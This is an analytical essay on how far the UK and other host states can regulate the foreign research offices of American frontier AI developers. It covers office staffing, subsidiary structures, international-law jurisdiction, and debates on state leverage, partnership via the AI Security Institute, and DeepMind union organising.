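# Host-state jurisdiction over frontier AI research sites outside the United States and China

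## Which research sites exist and what jurisdiction means

A researcher who works in London for an American AI company works under UK law, even if her shares are in a US corporation and the model she helps to train runs on computers in another country. Her rights at work come from British statutes, and she cannot sign most of them away by accepting a Californian contract, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies whatever law governs the contract. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that protection from unfair dismissal ordinarily covers people who work in Great Britain. Engineers in Zurich, Toronto and Tokyo are in a broadly similar position under local law.

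Several frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are American and have offices abroad. The host state is the country where such an office is located. The home state is the country where the parent company is incorporated and run, here the United States. What a host government gains from an office depends first on what its staff do. A research site is an office whose staff help design, train, test or secure models. A sales or policy office gives the host the same powers over the company as an employer and tenant, but no contact with model development.

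### The sites

London has by far the most. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters there and employed around 2,000 people in the UK in early 2026, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. Two smaller figures have appeared since. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a November WIRED report, says the group of DeepMind staff that two unions want to bargain for is roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published on 1 December 2026, gives 1,200, as if that were the whole London office. The two descriptions do not match, and neither figure counts all of DeepMind's UK staff, so 2,000 is still the best total, though it is most of a year old.

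ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports that OpenAI came to London in mid-2023, its first move outside the US. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* put the London staff at around 200 in April 2026, across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. Only about 30 were researchers when OpenAI announced, earlier that year, that London would become its largest research hub outside the US. OpenAI said these researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development, and listed data, evaluation, reliability and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). It also credited them with contributions to its coding tool Codex and to GPT-5.2. These claims come from OpenAI's announcement promoting the office, and "own" here means responsibility, not legal title.

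The company accounts allow a rough check on the mix. In *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, Ingham (2026) reported research and development costs of £117.8m and administrative expenses of £264.1m at the British subsidiary. If the administrative expenses include the research costs, research took a little under half of the money, a much larger share than 30 people out of 200 would suggest. Presumably the accountants count many engineers as research staff, or the researchers cost far more than their colleagues.

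Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had more than 200 people in London in April 2026. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) quotes Pip White, the company's regional head, describing the city as one of its "most important research and commercial hubs" outside the US. About 60 of the London staff were safety researchers early in the year. How the rest divide between engineering and sales is unknown.

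Anthropic's Zurich office, open since early 2025, is much smaller and much closer to pure research. inside-it.ch's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* cites a newspaper's count of about 20 people who state on LinkedIn that they work there in AI development, half of whom had joined within the previous six months. The count misses anyone without an up-to-date profile. According to Moneycab's *Presse*, the site's head, Neil Houlsby, has said that the team is developing Claude further. Job advertisements are consistent with this. *Anthropic expandiert in der Schweiz*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, lists openings for engineers in the post-training of production models, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. It also mentions a new sales team for Swiss banks and drug companies, so the office may not remain only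 a research site.

The companies have taken far more office space than they fill. OpenAI will have room for 544 people in London from 2027, and Anthropic has room for up to 800 there. Anthropic has also reportedly leased space for about 150 people in Zurich, though it has not confirmed this. I would not read these numbers as staffing forecasts. Blick's *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau* notes that Google left two newly refurbished office buildings in Zurich empty for years.

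Elsewhere the evidence is thin. Dublin is OpenAI's European headquarters, and *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) put the planned Irish hiring at 450. An applied lab normally fits existing models to customers' needs, and it is unclear whether anyone in Dublin works on frontier training. Tokyo looks mainly commercial. In September 2025, Anthropic announced an office there, its first in Asia, and a fivefold expansion of its applied AI team to meet demand abroad (Business Standard, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). OpenAI opened a Tokyo office in April 2024, also for largely commercial purposes.

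The case for counting Toronto as a research site rests on a group that Google set up there in 2017 around Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. The group's present size is unknown. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 mentions subsidiaries and operations in Canada, but it places the company's international offices only in "Europe and Asia-Pacific", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. The mention of Canadian subsidiaries therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has a laboratory in Canada.

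| City | Developer | Opened | Staff | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Google DeepMind | 2010, as an independent company | About 2,000 in the UK, early 2026 (Tech.eu) | Research, including work on Google's products |
| London | OpenAI | Mid-2023 | About 200 in April 2026 (RTÉ), some 30 of them researchers | Mixed |
| London | Anthropic | Before September 2025 | Over 200 in April 2026 (CDO Magazine), about 60 of them safety researchers | Mixed |
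| Zurich | Anthropic | Early 2025 | About 20 in AI development, November 2026 (inside-it.ch) | Mainly research; sales team planned |
| Dublin | OpenAI | Before 2026 | Unknown; 450 planned hires (Stan) | European headquarters and applied lab; frontier research unknown |
| Tokyo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Unknown | Mainly commercial |
| Tokyo | Anthropic | Announced September 2025 (Business Standard) | Unknown | Probably commercial |
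| Toronto | Google DeepMind | 2017, as part of Google Brain | Unknown | Research |

Apart from DeepMind's, these sites are small parts of large companies. Anthropic had 2,500 employees worldwide in January 2026, 1,300 of them around San Francisco, according to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026). By the end of September it had about 5,300, according to the prospectus figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The London office, with about 200 employees, was therefore less than a tenth of the company in the spring, and the Zurich office, with 20, was under half a per cent in the autumn. Headcount is a poor measure of the value of the work.

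### How DeepMind became part of Google

Unlike the other sites, DeepMind existed before it had a foreign owner. Its founders started it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Pulse Ghana's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* gives the price as £400 million. For some years after the sale, DeepMind ran as a distinct unit with its own name and projects in health and energy. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, put the staff at around 700 in 2017.

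In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, which had developed in California. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which became responsible for Gemini, Google's main family of models. The merger had both advantages and drawbacks for the UK. The head of Google's frontier research now runs staff in several countries from a London headquarters, an arrangement no other American developer has. But the London teams work on a shared product with colleagues in California, so it has become harder to attribute any model to the British laboratory alone.

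OpenAI and Anthropic opened their London offices as branches of their American businesses rather than by acquiring a British company, so the UK government had no sale to examine.

### Who employs the staff and who owns the models

Usually, a subsidiary registered in the host state signs the employment contracts, while the parent company in the home state pays the subsidiary for its work and owns the results.

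OpenAI's British subsidiary, OpenAI UK Ltd, charges its research and development to its parent. It employed 110 people on average in 2025, up from 55 the year before. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) describes the arrangement as cost-plus, meaning the parent reimburses the subsidiary's costs and adds a fixed margin. Turnover in 2025 was £293m and administrative expenses were £264.1m, which implies a mark-up of about 11 per cent if those expenses are the cost base. The arrangement left the subsidiary with a profit of £20.3m after tax, while the group as a whole spent about $34 billion that year on revenue of $13 billion.

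OpenAI UK relies on one buyer, its parent company, for its income, rather than on British customers. The parent can shrink it by commissioning less work. The British state also contributes a little: the accounts record £4.7m of income from a research tax credit.

Under UK copyright law, an employer is the first owner of what an employee writes in the course of the job, so code from the London office initially belongs to the London subsidiary. The parent needs a contract to acquire ownership, and corporate groups normally include that transfer in the agreement under which the subsidiary sells its services. Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and developers rely heavily on secrecy to protect them.

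DeepMind's finances followed the same pattern before the merger. Its turnover in 2017 came mostly from work for Google, according to a company spokeswoman. Public statements are less clear about which British company employs its staff today. When the unions asked for recognition in 2026, Google said that "Google UK" had received a letter about "Google DeepMind UK employees", as quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. This matters to workers and unions because the legal duty to respond falls on the specific company that employs the staff.

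### Jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce

The word "jurisdiction" covers two powers that international law treats separately. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for particular people, places or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, which it normally has only on its own territory.

The classic statement on jurisdiction comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the steamer put in at Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but that no general rule stops it from applying its laws to conduct elsewhere.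 Turkey could therefore apply its law to the collision, and it could enforce that law because the officer was in port. Most lawyers now think the court gave states too much freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, and would require a real link between the state and the conduct, such as nationality or effects on its territory.

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 is a modern example of prescribing. A foreign company that does part of its business in the UK commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf, even when the bribery takes place in a third country. By the same reasoning, Parliament could legislate on how any developer with a London office trains its models, wherever the training happens.

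The power to enforce is narrower. If a British subsidiary refuses to pay compensation that an employment tribunal has awarded to a worker, court officers can take the money from its UK bank account. They cannot do so in San Francisco, where the worker would have to ask an American court for help. The award also does not bind the parent company, because English company law treats parent and subsidiary as separate persons. The parent may still choose to pay, and usually has good reason to if it has an office and customers in London.

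### What a host can reach

Host-state jurisdiction is clearest over the people who work at a site. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian descent has brought a claim for unfair dismissal after protesting against the company's work for the Israeli government. Google disputes the claim, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, which draws on The Guardian's reporting. British law governs the dispute. The host state also decides who may come to the country to work, which matters to companies that recruit worldwide.

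A host state also has jurisdiction over premises. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that new UK rules gave unions a right to enter workplaces in the autumn of 2026, and that within days Google agreed to let the union Prospect recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross. Google's home state had no part in that decision.

The third thing a host state can regulate is transactions, meaning sales, acquisitions and contracts with a party in the country. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that DeepMind's deal to receive patient data from the Royal Free hospital in London was unlawful. In 2026 Anthropic offered British banks access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown security flaws in software. The Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre held talks with the banks, according to City AM's *UK chief executives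 scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. Those bodies have firm authority over a British bank but much less over the company that built the model. States usually control developers through transactions in this indirect way, by using their authority over the local party.

A host state's jurisdiction does not extend to the parent company's board. Seven founders of Anthropic jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and a trust generally has the power to elect most of the directors. A host state has no role in either arrangement, and collective bargaining does not give it one. The unions at DeepMind asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported an understanding that business strategy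 and corporate governance fall outside the scope of bargaining. DeepMind is a partial exception only in that its chief executive works in London and a British court can summon him, but the court cannot make Alphabet, Google's parent, change its strategy.

A model's weights are files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A state can seize a copy stored on its territory, or order someone within its borders to hand one over. Developers rarely disclose where the copies are or which employees can retrieve them. A British court might in principle order a London researcher with the right credentials to retrieve weights from an American data centre, but the parent company could prevent this by cancelling the credentials.

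A host state's jurisdiction over premises extends to computing power when the machines are in that state, but mostly they are elsewhere. The UK had hoped to change that. In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which would start with 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips and later have more than 30,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project and blamed energy costs and the regulatory environment. A week later it announced the new London office.

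## The main views on what a host government gains

Writers on these research sites mostly agree about who owns them but disagree about how much leverage the sites give a host government. Leverage is the ability to change a developer's decision by imposing a burden or withholding a benefit, and a state can have jurisdiction without it. For example, a tribunal's ruling on a dismissal at DeepMind may not affect what Google builds. A government without jurisdiction over a company may still get what it wants by offering something in return.

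Some British writers think that having a laboratory in the country gives ministers power they have barely used. Sceptics reply that the parent company and the US government keep the power wherever the researchers work. A third group expects governments to gain more by working with developers than by giving them orders. Union organisers at DeepMind think the researchers hold the leverage. Almost all of this writing concerns Britain, and much of it concerns DeepMind alone, so it applies only partly to Zurich, Toronto or Tokyo.

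### DeepMind as a national asset

The usual starting point is Ian Hogarth's June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. Hogarth, a British technology investor, later chaired the government taskforce that grew into the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models. He predicted that progress in machine learning would make AI the most important area of government policy, and that states would respond by backing national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers.

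His case for Britain rested on the scarcity of talent. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading-edge AI research, and perhaps 70,000 could understand their work and help turn it into products. He compared the 700 to the few physicists who could have designed an atomic bomb in the 1940s. A country where many of the 700 live has an advantage its rivals cannot quickly buy, and he thought the UK and Canada had far more than their share of these researchers.

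He also believed that medium-sized states could afford the computing power. In 2018 the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, which is small compared with a national budget, so in theory Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could compete directly with the US and China. Britain planned to spend about £500 million on AI over several years. He asked what would happen if it spent closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion.

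Hogarth listed the measures a state can take to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common. The most common were research grants, favourable standards and subsidies for venture capital, followed by direct investment in companies and large state purchases from them. The rarest were blocking foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships, and finally nationalisation. He expected governments to use the rare measures more within a few years. France had already announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need its approval.

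DeepMind was his main example. Google bought it after its early success in training software to play Atari games but before AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He conceded that Google had been an excellent parent company, and that to follow the same plan alone DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars by 2018, which would have been very hard for a company with no revenue. He still found it hard to believe that the sale had not left Britain worse off. He asked whether the government should have blocked it, and whether the government might still buy DeepMind back and make it independent.

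By his account, neither main party had an answer. Conservative MPs brought up British Leyland, the carmaker whose failure under state ownership is still cited in British politics as a reason not to rescue companies. Labour's leaders were more interested in the railways. The government of 2014 had paid even less attention. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), ministers made no formal statement about the sale of DeepMind, and the company came up in Parliament only once that year, in a general debate on research spending several months after the deal closed.

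Hogarth's essay is stronger evidence for the value of owning a laboratory than of hosting one. Most of the measures on his list work through money or control of a company's shares, and he wanted DeepMind to be independent because he thought its presence in London under a foreign owner was not enough. The researchers are the only benefit that comes from location alone. He was also uneasy about the nationalism he predicted, which he called a dangerous path. He hoped that AI would become a global public good, with DeepMind eventually an international non-profit. He saw a stronger Britain as a step towards that, because it would be a credible participant in international negotiations.

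Later British writers still treat DeepMind as an asset but have mostly stopped proposing to buy it. Balayev, a former London mayoral candidate writing for the website ConservativeHome, counts the laboratory's London headquarters and Britain's universities among the strengths of the country's research base. He accepts that Britain cannot outspend its rivals, since private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the US and $4.5 billion in the UK. He proposes that Britain set standards, build alliances and remain a credible place to do research, and says explicitly that he is not arguing for state ownership. DeepMind's presence helps that programme, but he does not explain how a minister would use it to obtain a concession from Google.

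A Bloomberg column from August 2026, which ThePrint ran as *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), argues that the location of the top job is what matters to a host country, because big decisions are made there, other well-paid posts collect nearby, and the cluster attracts more companies. In the columnist's view, DeepMind had been an unusually good deal for Britain in this respect, because after the takeover it took charge of the other AI work at Alphabet, its American parent.

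Demis Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind from London. In August 2026, Google announced new roles for him and for Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, in messages to staff that Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of the laboratory and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the restructuring to delayed models and a string of senior departures. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, Google's base in California, within the previous year, and that oversight of the Gemini models had moved with him. A British court could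 once summon the head of the laboratory at his place of work, but it can no longer count on being able to do so.

Google made this change through a reorganisation. Hogarth's measures apply only when a company is sold, so they would not have stopped its leadership from moving across the Atlantic. Promises extracted at the time of a takeover might have helped, but ThePrint's columnist doubts those too. Pfizer offered Downing Street commitments when it tried to buy AstraZeneca in 2014, and SoftBank pledged to raise headcount in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. Such pledges usually expire or leave room for evasion. The columnist instead proposes a deeper British capital market, so that companies like DeepMind have less reason to sell.

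### Control by the parent and the home state

Sceptics would say that the move to California only showed where the power had been since 2014. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes mainly about AI and "middle powers" (his term for advanced economies other than the United States and China), has made the fullest sceptical argument. His January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addressed AI safety campaigners, many of whom hoped to use European, British or Canadian law to change how American companies develop their models. Leicht called the idea that middle powers can exert that kind of influence "untenable". In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) paraphrase him as saying that such regulation "was always marginal and is now counterproductive".

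Leicht argues that a country may present its law as a condition for selling in its market, but that the law in effect regulates development if the market is too valuable to leave and a company cannot sensibly build a separate model for it. Companies know this, and when a condition becomes burdensome, they can quickly enlist the US government and have economic weight of their own. Leicht already sees this in the European Union's AI Act. The EU has delayed its enforcement several times, and he doubts that the EU will ever enforce it against a frontier developer in a way that hurts.

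He explains that the EU's earlier data protection law changed the behaviour of American companies because officials negotiated it at a technical level, before American politicians or voters cared. Companies built their systems around it, and by the time opposition arose the rules were hard to undo. Each later law has met opposition sooner. Presidents now deal with AI themselves, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind its technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to behave very differently.

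The separate claim that such regulation backfires is more about politics than law. Safety campaigners now face the charge in the US that they are importing European rules, and in their own countries they appear willing to use scarce national bargaining power on a global cause. Leicht would rather they work on what middle powers control, such as defences against misuse of AI and protection for economies whose income may flow to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises governments to compete to adopt frontier AI well, because middle powers can lead that race. Leicht thinks failing would have serious consequences, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, that by default countries without their own frontier models take on the risks of AI and few of its benefits.

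Most of this evidence comes from the EU's market rules and from attempts at treaties, and a country that hosts research staff is in a different position. When Britain enforces a rule on unfair dismissal or whistleblowing, it acts only against the local employer, without threatening to close its market or asking the company to alter a model. Washington has little reason to defend Google's position in a dispute over holiday pay. The argument applies much more strongly to a British law governing how developers train or test their systems, and the American reaction to such a law would probably resemble the one Leicht describes.

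Leicht has himself qualified this position. In March 2026, when the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic and had moved to bar it from defence supply chains, some Europeans suggested inviting the company to leave the US altogether. Leicht thought this hopeless in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at a single American project, about seventeen times the roughly 57,000 AI chips in the EU's whole public supercomputing programme, and it had other computing contracts as well. The company was also preparing to sell shares in New York, and the US government could restrict a departing company's access to American chips. At this scale, Hogarth's 2018 hope that a medium-sized state could pay for frontier computing out of its ordinary budget is also unrealistic.

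Yet the same essay names three gains for a country that hosts part of a developer: influence over the supply of AI services, through data centres on its territory; better security for contracts that promise access to American models; and some tax revenue. Contracts are more secure, Leicht argues, because the government can respond to a breach. If a company breaks a contract for access to its newest models, perhaps under orders from Washington, the government can stop the local data centre from serving anyone else, which gives the company a reason to honour the contract. He adds, in a single sentence, that very similar logic applies to talent, share listings and intellectual property.

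The argument is weaker for talent than for data centres. A state can order a data centre to shut down, and the machines cannot be moved overnight, but it cannot compel researchers to work and would do itself great harm by stopping them from leaving the country. It could make an office expensive or unpleasant to run, but the company might respond by hiring elsewhere. Leicht himself sees a related danger that a developer could build a large presence abroad while keeping everything important in America, leaving the host with little gain.

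The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is sceptical of the gains on economic policy grounds. It describes DeepMind as a symbol both of Britain's skill in AI and of its failure to compete at the frontier without American patronage. According to figures the institute took from the *Financial Times* in 2023, the British share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it, so one American-owned company accounted for almost three-quarters of the British share. Britain had only 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the time, and DeepMind had cited access to computing as a reason for selling itself to Google.

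The institute also questions the standard by which ministers judge success. If a government measures itself by frontier research, it will court the few companies that can do it and neglect the question of what an AI industry should do for the rest of the economy. This objection is more radical than Leicht's, because he wants hosts to bargain better for frontier AI, whereas the AI Now Institute thinks the pursuit of frontier status has set British policy on an unproductive course. The citation figures are three years old and predate the growth of the OpenAI and Anthropic offices in London. Those offices would raise the British share if their staff publish, but would also increase the country's dependence on such companies.

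The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, reaches a similar conclusion about Britain. It describes a "DeepMind pattern" in which Britain produces excellent research, cannot finance its growth and sells it abroad, keeping some influence but no sovereign control. Dependence became a more practical worry in 2026. Roa Powell, a research fellow at the think tank IPPR, told PoliticsHome that technology companies had repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from countries that regulate them. In June, a US export control action interrupted access to two Anthropic models, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites this as showing that Washington can cut off allies immediately.

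### Influence by partnership

The next view accepts much of the sceptics' account of where power lies but draws a more hopeful conclusion, that a host unable to command a frontier developer can still become useful to one. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of this view. They wrote it in July for the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Carnegie, the Washington think tank that also published Leicht and Ball, published it.

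Cavanaugh and Singer's main evidence is AISI. They say it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which let it look for vulnerabilities before the models reached critical national infrastructure. AISI has no general legal power to demand a model, so it got this access because Anthropic trusted it and presumably found its testing valuable. Cavanaugh and Singer think the benefits extend beyond the institute's own testing. More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report under British leadership, with advisers nominated by over thirty governments, and an industry of more than 12,500 people who test and certify AI systems has grown up around AISI.

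They also argue that Britain should back companies such as Fractile and OLIX, which develop AI infrastructure, partly for the jobs and partly because it could offer their products to the US and China in return for access to frontier models. To do this, the government has to fix some domestic problems, including industrial electricity prices three times those in America and waits of up to fifteen years to connect a data centre to the grid.

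The leverage that Cavanaugh and Singer describe comes from a public institute and home-grown companies, which Britain would have even if every American laboratory left. Their argument does not involve the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest they come to discussing a research site is citing Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, as a sign of British strength in scientific AI. The offices may help indirectly, since AISI recruits from the same pool of people and its staff can meet developers' researchers without travelling overseas. But Cavanaugh and Singer do not make that case, and a country with no frontier laboratory could in principle follow most of their advice.

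Ministers have talked in similar terms. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in July 2026 that nations had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it", as quoted by Cavanaugh and Singer. In 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, claimed that Britain was among the top three nations in AI, a boast that the AI Now Institute treats as typical of the period. Neither statement specifies what a developer must do. Narayan's doesn't specify how Britain would shape AI either, and it is compatible with legislation. The case for partnership therefore has to rest more on AISI's record than on ministers' promises.

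Other writers on this side differ over what Britain should bring to a partnership. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that full independence in AI is out of reach and that small groups of countries should combine complementary strengths. In *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), Chatham House advises against trying to match American or Chinese computing power. It recommends enough capacity in Britain to run models for critical uses, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and cooperation with other middle powers. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the think tank British Progress identifies that mission as leverage and calls computing power its most tangible form. It wants enough capacity under British legal and operational control to keep essential public, scientific and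 security work going if foreign models become unavailable.

That last proposal shows how close partnership can be to command. Computing power under British legal control is valuable in a negotiation because ministers could, if necessary, give orders about it. Balayev similarly argues that independent testing of frontier models should be an international norm rather than voluntary. If developers had to submit to testing, Britain would no longer depend on their goodwill for it.

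The weakness of influence by invitation is that the developer can withdraw the invitation. Anthropic can decide model by model whether to let AISI in, and a future management, or a future US government, may see less benefit in doing so. The defenders' best reply is that a statutory right to inspect a model might produce only a minimal legal response, whereas AISI now gets engineers' time and candid answers. This is untested in Britain, because no British government has yet compelled a frontier developer to open a model for testing.

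### The researchers' own leverage

Like Hogarth, people trying to organise a union at DeepMind start from the scarcity of people who can do the work, but they think it gives power to the workers themselves. Steinhorn interviewed Sofia Liguori, a physicist who had resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, and two anonymous DeepMind employees who support the union.

The argument is that DeepMind cannot easily replace its researchers, that models change so fast that a newcomer might spend the training period learning a system already being replaced, and that the models need constant attention. The organisers say DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has made no layoffs in years. Liguori told Steinhorn that the companies behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close.

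Beyond pay, the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armed forces automate killing or let governments conduct surveillance. Anger over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza prompted much of the campaign. According to the organisers, DeepMind says a union may not bargain over which contracts the company takes.

On this view, the host state contributes legal protection for workers. British law can oblige an employer to deal with a union and can protect people who strike or speak out, but the workers decide what to ask for. Liguori goes further, arguing that no regulation of AI can succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. If that is right, employment law helps regulate AI through workers, who are more numerous than any staff a ministry could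 hire.

All three of Steinhorn's sources support the campaign, and Hard Reset, the newsletter that carried the interviews, belongs to the Worker Agency, which campaigns for workers. The account of management's fears is therefore second-hand. There are some signs that DeepMind is under pressure. The organisers say it has been timid in opposing them, and it is considering changing a contract term that bars employees for life from disparaging the company. They attribute this partly to Liguori's public criticism, which suggests that embarrassment may have influenced the company as much as any threat to stop work.

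It is also uncertain how long the leverage will last. Organisers told Steinhorn that researchers should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made them replaceable too. A London strike would also stop only London's part of the work on Gemini, and colleagues in California could continue at least some of the rest.

However strong this leverage is, it belongs to the staff, not the government. DeepMind's staff might refuse military work that a British government wanted done, perhaps for its own armed forces. Ministers could use the workforce against the parent company only if they and the staff wanted the same thing.

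### Whether Britain hosts a frontier developer

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "host". In their survey, for example, Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. They write that such a state cannot regulate at the point of model creation.

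Schwab and colleagues test this in two steps. They first ask whether any developer has its headquarters in the jurisdiction. If so, they ask whether that developer had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. California uses the same threshold in its law on frontier models. They take their estimates of training size from published third-party sources. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold. The UK is one of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, but they do not treat it as a boundary case.

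Britain's classification depends on what counts as the developer. If the developer is Google, or its parent Alphabet, the headquarters is in California and Britain hosts no frontier developer. If the developer is Google DeepMind, its headquarters was in London on 30 July 2026, and its larger models presumably pass the threshold. The two-step test has no rule for choosing between these readings. Classifying by corporate ownership is defensible, since the parent can overrule the laboratory, but it ignores where people design the models.

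The reasoning behind the definition of a middle power fits Britain less well than the definition itself. Schwab and colleagues say that middle powers must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax, but some of that building happens in King's Cross, London. The UK taxes the subsidiaries that employ researchers there, and Parliament could require a licence for their work. A British rule on how London staff test a model before release would regulate the model as it is built, at least for the part built by those staff.

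Several things that are usually found together in one country are split between countries at DeepMind, so the answer to what a host government gains depends on which of them is used as the test.

| Possible test of hosting | Is Britain a host of Google DeepMind? | What the test picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the parent | No | Ownership of the results and the final say |
| Headquarters of the laboratory | Yes | Formal seat of the research organisation |
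| Workplace of the person who runs it | Yes under Hassabis; no under Kavukcuoglu | Day-to-day direction of research |
| Location of the computers used for training | Mostly no | Physical control of machines and of stored models |
| Workplace of the researchers | Yes, for a large share | Authority over employment and conduct at work |

The choice of test matters less for the other sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are run from San Francisco, so London, Zurich and Tokyo count as their hosts only under the last test.

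Schwab and colleagues find that outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The explanation for Britain's lack of such a duty depends on how the country is classified. If Britain is a middle power in their sense, the lack looks like a result of its position, because the developers are out of its reach. If Britain hosts a frontier laboratory, successive governments at least partly chose not to impose a duty, and ministers can be asked to justify that choice.

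The four views rely on different rows of the table. Leicht's January essay concerns countries other than the United States and China, the two where companies develop frontier models, so it sorts countries by where companies are headquartered. In his March essay, he counts infrastructure and, briefly, talent. Hogarth wanted British ownership and valued the people. The organisers' view relies only on the last row. Two writers could therefore agree on every fact about DeepMind and still disagree about whether Britain is a host.

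### The points in dispute

Apart from the definition, the views part on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

Hogarth assumed that a determined state could block a sale or even reverse one. The organisers assume that a British union can bargain over which projects its members work on, but DeepMind says it cannot. Whether the law permits these things depends on particular statutes, and the answer may differ between areas of law. A host could therefore have more power to regulate employment than research.

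An engineer in London may one day face conflicting legal instructions from Britain and the United States. Sceptics expect the American instruction to prevail, because the US parent company must follow it and controls the models and the money. Writers who see DeepMind as a national asset seldom discuss such conflicts. They matter most for security rules and access to models, and hardly at all for ordinary terms of employment.

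A host government's bargaining position depends on whether a company can move its research from London or Zurich to California. Kavukcuoglu's relocation shows that leaders can make that move, but it is much weaker evidence that a thousand researchers with families, mortgages and offers from nearby competitors could. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* addresses the opposite case, in which a whole company leaves America. Leicht also thinks that unrealistic, and if they are right, no host will acquire a frontier developer that way.

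On whether governments achieve more by asking companies or ordering them, Cavanaugh and Singer can cite AISI's early access to Mythos, and Leicht can cite the troubles of the EU's AI Act. Neither example settles the question, because a company may agree to a request partly to avoid a law. A government's powers might therefore contribute to its success even if it has never used them.

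## Union recognition and strikes at Google DeepMind in London

AI researchers are scarce, and the organisers at DeepMind want to use the leverage this gives them to win a formal right to bargain, which British law has a procedure for granting. If they succeed, DeepMind will be the first frontier developer anywhere with a recognised union. But the procedure was written for disputes about pay, hours and holidays, and the organisers' main grievance is that the American and Israeli armed forces use Google's AI.

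### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

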